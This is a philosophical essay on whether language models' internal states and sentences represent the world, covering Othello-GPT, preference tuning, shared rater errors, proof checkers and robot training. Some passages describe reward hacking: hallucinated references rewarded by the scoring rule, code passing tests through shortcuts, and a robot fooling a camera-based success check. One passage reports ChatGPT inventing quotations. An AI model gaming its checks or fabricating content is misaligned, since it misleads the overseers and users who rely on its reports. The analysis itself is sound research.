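Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a world-involving function while it processes a prompt. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical computer codes, and the model then did well at producing codes for other colour words. Whether a code is right depends on the colour, not on how people usually write. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that processing the examples amounts to optimising for this task, and that it should select suitable activation patterns. It is doubtful that this is selection, because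 the patterns don't need to compete and the weights don't change. But the activations could have a world-involving function without being selected, if the function is derived. If training has given the model a mechanism for picking up whatever task its prompt contains, an activation that helps it with colour codes could get a function from that mechanism.

### A board inside a text predictor

Board games offer a simpler test, because we know exactly what produced the text. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, such as "f5 d6 c3 d3 c4". It doesn't record which discs changed colour.

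In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games, with no description of the board or the rules. Researchers then recovered the board position from the network's activations using probes, which are simple programs that try to read a particular fact from activations. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Nanda and colleagues showed that the activations mark each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move, or belonging to the opponent. When the researchers altered the activations to mark an opponent's disc as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the network uses its information about the position to predict moves.

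Training would favour this because a network that tracks the position doesn't have to learn the legal replies to each transcript separately. For example, "f5 d6 c3 d3 c4" and "f5 d6 c4 d3 c3" lead to the same position, so the same replies are legal after both and the network can treat them alike.

Later research has complicated this result. Millière and Buckner report that Othello-GPT seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but usually produce the right answer together, rather than a single consistent method for computing the position. They also say there is no evidence that it uses its internal board to try out future moves. It may therefore not have a world model on stricter definitions, which require a representation to be consistent throughout or to support planning.

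The states for single squares could still be true or false. Suppose that, in an unusual position, the network's local rules combine to mark c3 as the opponent's, although it belongs to the player about to move. In training, states like this one improved the network's predictions when they matched who held the square. On a theory like Millikan's, the state is therefore false, even though the transcript contains no mistake. The network's shortcuts don't count against this, since animals use shortcuts too. For example, wiring that responds to any symmetrical pattern can still have the function of detecting another animal's face.

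It is less clear that the position is anything outside the text, because it follows from the list of moves by the rules of Othello, just as the number of vowels in a sentence follows from its letters. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the accuracy of these states depends on the actual state of the game, not merely on linguistic patterns. But a computer can generate millions of legal transcripts by choosing random moves, without players or a physical board. A network trained on these would have states about something more abstract than token frequencies, which already goes beyond Mallory's conclusion about word2vec, but its states wouldn't have to match anything we couldn't work out from the transcript.

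Suppose the transcripts come from games that people played on real boards. In one game, the first five moves are f5, d6, c4, d3 and c3, but the scorekeeper writes c3 instead of c4 for the third move. The record then begins "f5 d6 c3 d3 c3", as if Black had played c3 twice. After the first four recorded moves, the network marks c3 as taken, although it is empty on the real board, and gives almost no probability to c3 as the next move.

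In this case, there is a good argument that the network's state is false about a physical board. The positions of real discs explained which moves people made, and the network predicted those moves well when its states matched the discs. If the same network had learned from randomly generated games, there would be no physical board for its state to be false about. So whether the state is about real discs may depend on where the transcripts came from, and we couldn't find this out by examining the network alone.

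Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case because their pieces are fixed and their rules are explicit. They expect pre-training on ordinary text to give a model's states world-involving functions only in limited domains.

### When does a match with the world count?

Researchers have found that the internal states of ordinary language models also match parts of the world. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words, such as "violet" or "turquoise", produced more similar activations when the colours themselves were more similar, a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found that values along certain dimensions of a model's activations followed the order of historical events, so that an event in the middle of a period produced an intermediate value.

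Philosophers call a match of this kind a structural correspondence, and Shea's theory allows it as one basis for content. Williams argues that it isn't enough for representation, because such matches are too common. The distances between some activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids. A correspondence can give a state content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. On several models of route planning, for example, a rat finds the shortest way to a goal because connections in its brain match the layout of its surroundings.

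Researchers have noticed a match between the states of language models and the similarities between colours, but the models might instead exploit a match between their states and the way people use colour words. Because that use mirrors the similarities between colours, the states would then match the colours only as a side effect.

Williams sets two requirements for exploitation. One is that the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of this in how models name capitals. In certain layers, the models added a vector to their activations that turned a state that would have led to "Poland" into one that led to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it often moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" or from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent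 of cases.

The other requirement is that the model's success must depend on how well its states match the world. Whether it does depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Following Shea, Williams takes the task to be whatever training stabilised. Pre-training does not penalise a likely continuation for being false, so the task of a pre-trained model is to predict text.

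This agrees with Hofweber and colleagues about the model as a whole. But Williams thinks that a pre-trained model could use real facts at an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start with the real capitals and then adjust its answer. In the Australian example, it might have a state that pairs Australia with Canberra, use that state directly in an encyclopaedia article and override it in casual writing. Or it might have learned two habits of writing, one for each kind of source. A model of either kind would have an average loss of 0.39, so we couldn't tell from their predictions which one contained a state about Australia's capital.

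Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on a match with the world or with patterns in the text. Researchers would alter the activations in some layer to match the real capitals more closely, separately alter them to match the pairs of names that occur together most often, and compare the effects on prediction. The experiment depends on countries whose names occur more often with another city than with the capital. Australia, with "Sydney", and Nigeria, with "Lagos", may be examples. If matching the real capitals improved prediction more, that would be evidence that the model relied on a match with the world.

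Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They located directions in the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. Pushing the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams argues that because neither model had been trained on human feedback, the researchers should have measured success by how probable an answer was in ordinary text, not by whether it was correct. Williams also points out that they didn't test the rival explanation that the models relied on which place names occur together.

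Even a complete version of the experiment might leave some doubt about whether the layer answers to the text or to the world. If matching the real capitals improved prediction, we could conclude that the layer wasn't just storing the most common pairs. But a layer that stored the capitals careful writers give would produce the same result. To distinguish storing the facts from storing what careful writers say, we would need a subject on which careful writers are usually wrong. On such a subject, matching the facts would tend to make prediction worse.

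### Text that depends on what happened

In pre-training, a state lowers the loss only by helping to predict the text that comes next. If everything people write about any given subject is correct, the training history fits equally well with the state representing the subject and with it representing what people write about the subject. The history of the toads at Fodor's pond is ambiguous in the same way. If people often get the subject wrong, the training history fits better with the state representing what they write.

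The case for saying that a model's states answer to the world is stronger when a single event explains many different passages. Suppose a witness in a trial transcript says she was in Leeds on Tuesday, when she was really in York. Later in the transcript there is evidence from a hotel bill, telephone records and a parking fine, all from York. A model that picks up small clues in her testimony and goes into a state corresponding to her being in York will predict this evidence better than a model that relies on her statement. The bill, the records and the fine have few words in common, but they are all in the transcript because she was in York. If training retained states of this kind because they improved predictions in such cases, it is reasonable to say that they are about where people really were.

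But a detective novel can tell the same story as a court transcript when nobody was really in York. Models learn from both, and the same kind of state would be useful for both. What its successes have in common is that someone was in York in the situation the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that language models do have states that carry information about the things a text mentions and how they are related. A state about the described situation isn't about words, and it can be wrong, for instance if it places a character in Leeds when the plot requires her to be in York. But whether it is right doesn't depend on what actually happened.

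A model might also treat factual reports differently from fiction. This would help it predict text, because people who have never met often give matching reports of the same event, while unrelated novels don't match in this way. If a state helped the model use what it learned from one report to predict another, the event itself might best explain why the state helped. However, writers also agree when they copy one another or share a mistake, so we would have to know why they agreed before we could say what the state was about.

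Hofweber and colleagues accept that truth can become the standard without any later training if someone selects the training text for being true. Suppose a publisher removes every sentence that names Sydney as Australia's capital, because those sentences are false. A state that pairs Australia with Canberra then lowers the loss partly because Canberra is the capital. They say that text that is true by luck isn't enough. So if two publishers produced the same text, one by checking facts and the other by accident, they could train identical models, but truth would be the standard for only one model's states.

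Søgaard objects to a similar consequence of theories on which only fine-tuning connects a model to the world. People constantly copy models and develop the copies separately, so he thinks this consequence quickly leads to absurd results. But anyone who accepts a historical theory of function has already accepted that identical systems can differ in this way. A more practical difficulty is that publishers can remove only what they believe is false. A checker who thinks Lagos is the capital of Nigeria will delete the sentences that correctly name Abuja and keep those that name Lagos.

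## Does training on human feedback or checked answers make truth the standard?

After pre-training, developers ask people which of a model's answers are better. Like the publisher's fact-checkers, these people can go only by what they believe. But they can rank an answer lower because they think it is false, which never happens when a model only predicts text. Does this make the model's states answerable to the facts, or only to what people think the facts are?

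### How preferences change a model

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference tuning, it also learns from worse ones. People choose between two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways of doing this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate any answer. The reward model then does the scoring, and training keeps the language model fairly close to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of answers themselves. If A is the answer that somebody chose and B is the one they rejected,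 the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(new A / old A) − ln(new B / old B)])

Here "old A" is the probability the model gave A before preference tuning, and "new A" is the probability it gives A now. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developers choose.

Suppose a pre-trained model names Canberra as Australia's capital 40 percent of the time and Sydney 60 percent, and a rater chooses Canberra. Before any tuning, the new and old probabilities are the same, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the model changes to 80 percent for Canberra and 20 percent for Sydney, the expression becomes ln 2 − ln(1/3) = ln 6. With β set to 1, σ(ln 6) is 6/7, and the loss falls to 0.15. (Developers usually choose a smaller β. At 0.1 the same change would lower the loss only to 0.61, so training would push the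 model further from its old probabilities.)

If the rater had chosen Sydney, the same change in the model would have raised the loss to 1.95. The formula contains two answers, their probabilities and the rater's choice between them, but nothing about Australia. So any connection to the facts has to come from the reasons for that choice.

### States that help to produce accurate answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a simple case to argue that this connection is enough. After a model's pre-training and instruction tuning, judges rank its answers solely by which contain more truth and fewer falsehoods, and direct preference optimisation makes the higher-ranked answers more likely. The training strengthens internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are, not just on how people write. On their account, those states therefore have the function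 of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent it when the information is wrong.

Real raters also care whether an answer is helpful, harmless and pleasant to read. Someone may prefer a clear answer with a small mistake to a correct one that is hard to follow. Training can therefore keep a state that makes answers clearer, whether or not it makes them true. This limits the argument to states that training kept because they made answers more accurate, but doesn't refute the argument, since a toad also has many states that are not about flies.

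In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod says he thinks fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content. He says we ask whether language models mean anything because of their impressive performance, which comes mostly from pre-training. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it beat the best previous results on a range of language tasks, even those of fine-tuned models. Grindrod also quotes Lederman and Mahowald, who say that models without human feedback already "produce apparently meaningful text". It would be odd if a brief extra stage that had been available for years turned meaningless states into meaningful ones.

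Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate matters. An edge-detecting cell in the visual system represents something, although it does nothing very impressive, and a model might write fluently without any of its states being about the world. This reply seems right for any theory that bases content on history. The vending machine acquired a new standard of correctness when a company in Panama chose it to detect a different coin, although nothing inside it changed.

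Another of Grindrod's examples helps his opponents. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words don't refer to anything. The model would presumably learn to predict this language well and could produce new text in the same style. But nobody could train it to give true answers, because no sentence in the language would be true or false. So training for accuracy requires sentences that can be true or false, which pre-training doesn't, even if training for accuracy adds little to a model's fluency.

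The description of fine-tuning as marginal is also out of date. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it has become increasingly central to what models can do. But Grindrod's objection still leaves the question of how much of a model post-training affects. If the raters see only questions about geography, their choices give no new function to a circuit that the model uses only for chess. A circuit for capital cities can get a new function even if its weights hardly change, as long as training would have changed them had they led to false answers. Only some of the model's states would then be answerable to the facts.

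### What do the raters pass on?

Post-training may also make people's beliefs about the world, instead of the world itself, the standard that a model's states have to meet. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, takes this position. According to its abstract, the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words appear together, and fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in their writing and in their judgements of a model's answers. The abstract adds that a system doesn't have to represent the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned.

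One obvious reason to hold this view of fine-tuning is that a rater's choice depends on what she believes. If she believed Sydney was the capital of Australia, she would choose Sydney over Canberra, even though Canberra is the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a similar point, arguing that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

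But this reasoning also seems to apply to children. A pupil writes "Canberra" in a test and gets a tick because the teacher believes it is right. It doesn't follow that the pupil's belief is about the teacher's beliefs. The pupil can also use the belief for other things, such as booking a flight to see the Australian parliament, and these will go badly if the teacher was wrong. The case for truth as the standard is weaker for a model in training if its answer can lead only to approval.

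Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that a model's connection with the world is only derived from that of its raters. Frogs whose detectors responded to shadows went hungry, so the animal with the wrong state was also the one that suffered for it. In preference tuning, a rater who knows about the world compares a sentence with her own beliefs, and the model being trained receives only a number. Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection, but says that it selects for acceptable language, whereas evolution selected frogs for coping with their surroundings. He concludes that teleosemantics applies only where the selection itself involves contact with the things that a state is about.

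The case of a sniffer dog suggests that a signal can be true or false even when its standard is borrowed. Suppose a handler hides a drug in one of ten boxes and gives the dog a biscuit when it sits beside the right one. The reward depends on where the handler believes the drug is, and the dog has no need of its own to find it. Once, the handler mixes up the boxes and rewards the wrong choice. Most people would still say that the training taught the dog to detect the drug, and that its signal beside the wrong box was false. If the dog had instead learned to watch the handler's face, they would say that its signal was a sign of where the handler thought the drug was.

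Cojocariu could answer that the dog smells the drug, while a language model has no contact with Canberra. He argues that a frog's detector responds to a fly while the fly is there, whereas flies are only among the distant causes of a model's states. He imagines settlers taking a model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon change how they use words like "outside", because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps producing advice to step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on text from Mars.

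This is a serious limitation, but it isn't clear that it removes the model's content. An explorer who has been out of touch for a year may still believe that the old prime minister is in office. Her belief is false because it hasn't changed with the facts, and it couldn't be false if it had no content. The example shows that contact helps keep representations up to date. Cojocariu's argument that representations need contact to represent anything relies on a further claim, that reference depends on an organism's own experience of things. Teleosemanticists who don't require consciousness for representation will reject that claim.

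Stevan Harnad, who first formulated the problem of how symbols get their meaning, allows more room for indirect contact. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he says that most words can get their meaning through other words. His research on dictionaries suggests that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest. But a speaker must connect those 1,000 words to the world directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they stand for. Feedback on sentences doesn't provide this ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that linking the word "apple" to the sight and feel of apples connects one inner state to others, and that we would still have to explain what makes those other states about apples. If their history and function explain this, as teleosemanticists believe, then a different history might also make a state about apples even if no apple has ever caused it directly.

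### When every rater makes the same mistake

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 science questions. The raters are right about 990 of them but share ten false beliefs, including that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. So they mark down the answer "No, you can't" and approve "Yes, you can". The developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the answers.

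We might judge an answer by the facts, by the raters' beliefs, or by the reward. The reward can differ from the raters' beliefs because the reward model only predicts what they would say. For example, if the raters usually preferred answers with references, the reward model may give a high score to any answer that seems to have them.

| Answer | True? | Do the raters believe it? | High reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
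| "Jupiter is the largest planet." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You can't see the Great Wall from the Moon." | Yes | No | No |
| A false answer with an invented reference, which the raters would reject | No | No | Yes |

If we ignore the reward model's own mistakes, training favours matching the raters, because a model that always gives the answer the raters believe gets all 1,000 rewards, while one that always gives the true answer gets 990.

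This depends on the raters making the same mistakes. Suppose instead that five new raters vote on each answer, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which has a probability of about 0.9 percent. Out of 1,000 verdicts, about nine will be wrong, almost as many as before, but nobody can predict which nine. So the model can't do better than give the true answer every time, and the facts are the best explanation of its success. If all the raters believe the same myth, however, their mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and adding raters who share the belief won't remove the pattern.

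Suppose the training strengthens a state, W, that makes the model say you can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Is W false, or is it a true representation of what the raters believe?

The theories differ on W much as they did on the state that approved shortcuts in code. On Fodor's view of artefacts, W is false if it has a function, because the developers wanted true answers. On Shea's theory, W is correct if its function comes from the feedback, which stabilised whatever won approval, but false if its function comes from design. Neander's theory does not apply to W, because it covers only sensory states.

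On Papineau's theory, we have to decide what the model's answer is supposed to achieve. W has led to the right answer if the purpose is to win approval, but to the wrong one if it is to tell users how things are. Approval is the more immediate effect, and during training there may be no users to inform, so Papineau's preference for immediate functions seems to favour the raters' beliefs as the standard.

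Millikan's theory again allows both answers, because W can get one function from the feedback and another from the developers' intention to build an accurate model. The raters' beliefs explain all 1,000 of the model's successes. Someone who thinks the facts set the standard might reply that the truth explains 990 of them and that the other ten were lucky accidents, like the escape of the chameleon that a passer-by moved to a matching surface. But those ten successes weren't accidental, since the model was rewarded because the raters believed its answers.

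None of these theories gives us good reason to think that W represents the reward itself. Everything that training strengthens helps to earn reward, just as everything that evolution favours in a toad helps it to reproduce. If helping to earn reward were enough to make a state about reward, nearly all of a model's states would be about reward. A state could represent the reward if its job were to predict how an answer would score, but W has a more specific job.

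Whether we judge W against the facts or the raters' beliefs should depend on what the model has learned in general. If it learned the facts of science and memorised ten exceptions, W belongs to a system of states that succeeds because it matches the facts, and there is a good argument that W is false. The model might instead have learned what people like the raters tend to believe, as the sniffer dog might have learned to watch the handler's face. It should then also repeat an eleventh myth that none of the 1,000 questions mentioned, and W is better described as a true representation of popular belief. The ICML paper's conclusion would be right about the second model but not the first.

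A model could also contain both kinds of state, using one to track the facts and another to adjust the answer to its audience. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 post that a model's states may even pick out features that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to any human concept. "True" and "believed by the raters" are the two candidates that come naturally to us, but training need not produce states that track either.

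### Is a hallucination a malfunction?

If you ask a language model for a paper about penguins' flippers, it may give you a plausible author, title and year for a paper that doesn't exist. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* says hallucinations fit its view that models don't represent the world, but they aren't evidence for that view, because representations can be false.

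A representation can also be false without any malfunction, as with the small animal that ran from every rustle. Whether an invented reference is a malfunction depends on why the model produced it.

Truth probably isn't the standard for a model that has only been pre-trained. After "For more on penguins' flippers, see", the text is likely to continue with a name, a title and a year. Training favoured lower loss, and a model that has not learned of a real paper gets the lowest loss by giving high probabilities to plausible ones.

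Preference tuning can make accuracy part of what the model is supposed to achieve, but it can also encourage guessing. Suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of guessing the right reference. If a correct reference scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Training will then favour guessing, though four out of five guesses are false. If a wrong reference loses a point instead, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and training will favour "I don't know". The scoring rule therefore determines whether an invented reference is a failure or what training selected the model to produce.

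Even that failure need not mean that anything is broken. The model may have a working mechanism for recalling references but never have come across one about penguins. It is then like the coffee machine with no coffee in it. We could more reasonably call the failure a malfunction if the model had a mechanism that normally stopped it from guessing, and a fault in one copy of the file switched that mechanism off.

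So "hallucination" covers several different things. Any of them may disappoint the developers, and a user who looks for the paper will be disappointed too. But if the developers' scoring rule rewarded guesses, the model was doing what they trained it to do, and fixing it would mean changing the rule.

### Proofs and programs

If the trouble with human raters is that they reward what they believe, one solution is to train the model on problems where software checks the answer instead.

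A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. People or a model must first translate the theorem and proof into a formal language. Suppose that a and b are equal, and the model tries to simplify an equation by dividing both sides by a − b, which is zero. A tired reader might miss the mistake, but the checker will reject the step, and the model will get no reward even if mathematicians like the proof. A state that persists because it helps the model write steps the checker accepts plausibly means "this step follows", and is false when the step doesn't follow.

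This still depends on a working checker and on people's choice of axioms and definitions. In the main mathematical library for Lean, a widely used proof checker, any number divided by zero is zero by definition, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. The proof is correct for division as the library defines it, but that isn't what most people mean by division. A translator who overlooks the difference may give the model a formal theorem that doesn't match the one in the textbook, and the checker can't detect the mismatch. The problem of the raters' false belief could recur here as a shared misunderstanding of what the formal statement means.

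Proofs are also a special case because whether a step follows depends on rules, as does the board position reached by a series of random Othello moves. A model could be right about every proof and have no states about mountains or governments. Checking proofs can make the standard for a state independent of raters' opinions without making the state about anything physical.

Programs have the advantage that they have to run on a real machine. But a test usually compares the program's output with the output that its author expected, so it contains the author's beliefs. Suppose a programmer thinks that every fourth year is a leap year and writes a test that expects February 1900 to have 29 days. It had 28, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A correct program will fail this test, and one that shares the programmer's mistake will pass. Nobody rates the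 answer, but somebody's opinion still decides the reward. (The tests can also be too few, as they were when a shortcut passed by listing three expected results.)

Some checks on programs don't depend on anyone's opinion about the answer. Suppose developers reward a model when the program it writes gives the same output as an older one in less time. The model may develop a state that makes it avoid a certain kind of loop because such loops are slow. A clock measures how long they take, and everyone on the team could be wrong about it. If training kept the state because those loops took longer, we can reasonably say that the state is about how long programs take to run, and that it is false when a loop of this kind is fast. People chose speed as the goal, built the clock and picked the computer, and a loop that was slow in training might be fast on another machine, but those decisions don't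 determine which loops are slow.

### Robots

If a robot reaches for a cup and closes its hand on empty air, no human rater is needed to tell that it failed. But a robot body doesn't by itself give a language model any new functions. In SayCan, a 2022 system that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple actions, and a separate part of the system carries them out. The developers didn't train the language model further on whether those actions succeeded, so nothing in the robot's history could have favoured some of the model's states over others. Those states therefore mean whatever they meant before the model was connected to the robot.

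Training on pictures isn't enough either. CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and their captions, gets a lower loss when it matches each picture with the right caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives its states functions involving the world, since success requires only a match between two things in the training data.

They are more hopeful about systems whose training connects seeing, acting and succeeding. Their 2025 examples were RT-2 and OpenVLA, which build on models trained on text and images and learn to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Their 2026 post mentions Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which they say learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of movements. In their view, training keeps at least some of these systems' states because those states help the robot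 act in ways that bring about a certain result.

The strength of this argument depends on what the training measures. A robot can learn by copying recorded movements, and its loss then depends on how closely its movements match the recording. If a person guided the arm to a cup 30 centimetres away, the robot does well by predicting that movement, whether or not there is still a cup on the table. This is much like predicting text. The cup may still be part of the explanation, because the person was reaching for it and because the developers may have kept only recordings in which someone picked it up. But the robot's own success or failure at picking up the cup doesn't affect its training.

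The real distance to the cup plays a part if the robot tries the movement itself and training favours attempts that lift the cup. Suppose one of the robot's states varies with the distance to the cup, and the robot reaches 25 centimetres when the cup is 30 centimetres away. The hand closes too early and the attempt gets no reward. After many attempts, the remaining states are there because they matched the real distance well enough for the hand to reach the cup. This is close to the explanation of the toad's signal. The theories that disagree about W should agree here that a state corresponding to 25 centimetres is false.

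Training the robot still requires a way to check whether it has lifted the cup. If the check uses a camera, the robot may learn to hold its hand in front of the cup so that it seems to be touching it. A state that guides this trick persists because of how things look to the camera. A scale under the cup would detect the trick, but it would also register a lift if the robot tipped the cup off the table. If training happens in a simulator, success depends on the simulated cup, whose weight and friction may differ from those of any real cup. Developers can reduce these problems by using several checks that are unlikely to fail together. Independent raters are better than raters who share a myth for the same reason.

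Harnad thinks that a robot that could learn to recognise and handle things for itself might mean what it says, but only if its abilities came close to a human's. Cojocariu would ask for more, because he says that adding a camera to a system that learns from huge batches of data doesn't give it the kind of experience a child has when she meets one dog after another and cares about what happens. This may be a good reason to doubt that the robot understands anything about cups, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that its state is wrong about the distance, since the hand misses the cup whether or not the robot cares.

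Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, objects that engineers adjust a simple industrial controller, like a neural network, until it behaves successfully, and that a human judges the success in both cases. He asks what difference it makes that engineers understand the controller almost completely and the network hardly at all. It probably makes no difference to whether they have functions. Anyone who accepts that the robot's state can be wrong about a cup must either accept that the self-adjusting thermostat's number can be wrong about a house or say what further condition the robot meets. The robot is more likely to meet some of the conditions that critics propose, because it can use its estimate of the distance to grasp the cup, push it away or steer around it, while the thermostat can use its number only to control when the boiler starts.

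## Can a model's sentences be true or false if its internal states are not?

A printed timetable can be wrong about when a train leaves, even though it has no beliefs. Its words and numbers stand for a departure time because they belong to a system that people already use, and the timetable is wrong if the train leaves at another time. A language model's sentences are also made of words that people already use, so they might be true or false even if nothing inside the model is.

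Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, and that people who criticise chatbots already assume so. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which essays to send to a literary agent. It presented lines she had never written as quotations from her work. We can call this a false description of her essay only if ChatGPT's sentences have their ordinary English meaning. Stone and Stojnić think a system can produce sentences with that meaning without having a mind or any intentions. But a sceptic could say that the text caused a false belief without being false itself, as a cloud shaped like an arrow might send a walker the wrong way. To answer the sceptic, we need an account of how sentences get their meaning.

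### Why people keep using words

Millikan (2014), in *The Language - Thought Partnership*, argues that words and sentence forms have functions, much as hearts do. Their function is what they do for speakers and hearers that keeps people copying them. The function of ordinary statements, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. If they never did, hearers would stop believing them and speakers would have little reason to make them. Like mating displays, statements can often fail, as long as they succeed often enough for speakers to keep making them and hearers to keep believing them.

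"Hello!" also has a function, but no truth condition. A statement has a truth condition for the same reason that a bee's dance does. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can give an English speaker a true belief only if Canberra is the capital. The rules that connect English words and sentence forms with the world explain how such statements have informed people in the past, and these rules, like the bees' rule, also cover new cases.

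Suppose a joker tells a tourist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, hoping to make him lose a quiz. The sentence has one function from the history of English, which is to give the tourist a true belief, and another from the joker, which is to give him a false one. The sentence is false whatever the joker wants, because its truth condition comes from English.

*Millikan, meaning and minimalism* suggests that the idea of what something is selected for may not carry over properly from biology to language. But Millikan's explanation doesn't require genes, only that people keep using a linguistic form because of how others respond to it, just as an infant may keep crying in the way that brings its father soonest.

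### From human words to a model's words

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that the outputs of language models are meaningful. A word is meaningful on a given occasion only if its function helps explain why it was reproduced then. If an ant on a beach happens to trace the shape of an English sentence, the trail means nothing, because the functions of English words play no part in explaining it.

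Grindrod thinks a model's words have their usual meanings because their functions help to explain why the model produces them. Developers train the model on a record of people using words for various purposes. To predict the next word well, the model has to become sensitive to whatever led people to use that word, including what it does for speakers and hearers. This sensitivity then affects which words the model produces. The argument doesn't rely on the model having beliefs or intentions, or on its internal states having content, so Grindrod can doubt that pre-training gives those states functions involving the world and still hold that the model's sentences are about the world.

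Grindrod reaches the same conclusion from Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans divided the users of a name into those who know its bearer and can add to what the community believes about it, and those who only draw on those beliefs. Everyone alive today belongs to the second group when they talk about Aristotle. Grindrod thinks language models belong to it whatever they talk about. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

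### Does a model copy words in the right way?

In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) says that an act reproduces earlier acts if it would have been different, in the relevant respects, had they been different. This copying can be indirect, and people needn't know that they are following a convention. For example, they learn how far apart to stand in conversation without noticing that the distance varies between cultures.

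A trained model passes this test. If English speakers had always called the Australian capital "Tamberra", the model would write "Tamberra" too. Swamp LLM's weights match a trained model's only by chance, so it fails the test, and its sentences would be like the ant's trail.

But a parrot that has learned "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from its owner also passes, because it would have learned a different sentence from a different owner. Grindrod needs the further condition that the words' function helps to explain their use on this occasion. The parrot repeats the sentence to get biscuits, whatever anyone has asked. A model produces it after a question about Australia because people use such sentences to answer such questions, and post-training may strengthen this tendency because raters find the answers useful. Grindrod admits that a word's function helps to explain a model's use of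 it in a different way from a person's. One could also accept that the parrot's sentence is false and deny only that the parrot has told anyone anything.

Grindrod also wants to exclude bigram models, simple programs that choose each word based only on the one before it. Suppose one has learned from three sentences, "Sydney is hot", "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia is an island". It can produce "Sydney is the capital of Australia" by switching from the first sentence to the second at the word "is". But it can just as easily produce "Canberra is the capital of Australia is an island". It copies words and pairs of words but not the form of a statement, so it is partly an accident when it produces one. A large model keeps track of how the parts of a sentence fit together, so there is much better reason to think it copies the form as well.

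### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. They conclude that models' outputs have no meaning because models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main examples are ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret her words in a way that makes them true. So what Sita meant by "bat" seems to matter. They add that "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, and that any string of letters could have meant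 something else in some possible language. They conclude that something about the speaker must connect her words to one set of conventions rather than another.

This intention needn't be conscious. In Sita's case, it is enough that her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing similar happens in a model. The model learns only to predict tokens, which it receives as numbers. The same type of network can learn from images or proteins, and they think nothing inside the model encodes that its numbers stand for words.

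They accept that people can learn from a chatbot. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers by naming the bat, the user will naturally think of the animal and may gain a true belief. But they say the user is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call what the user reads into the answer "ersatz meaning".

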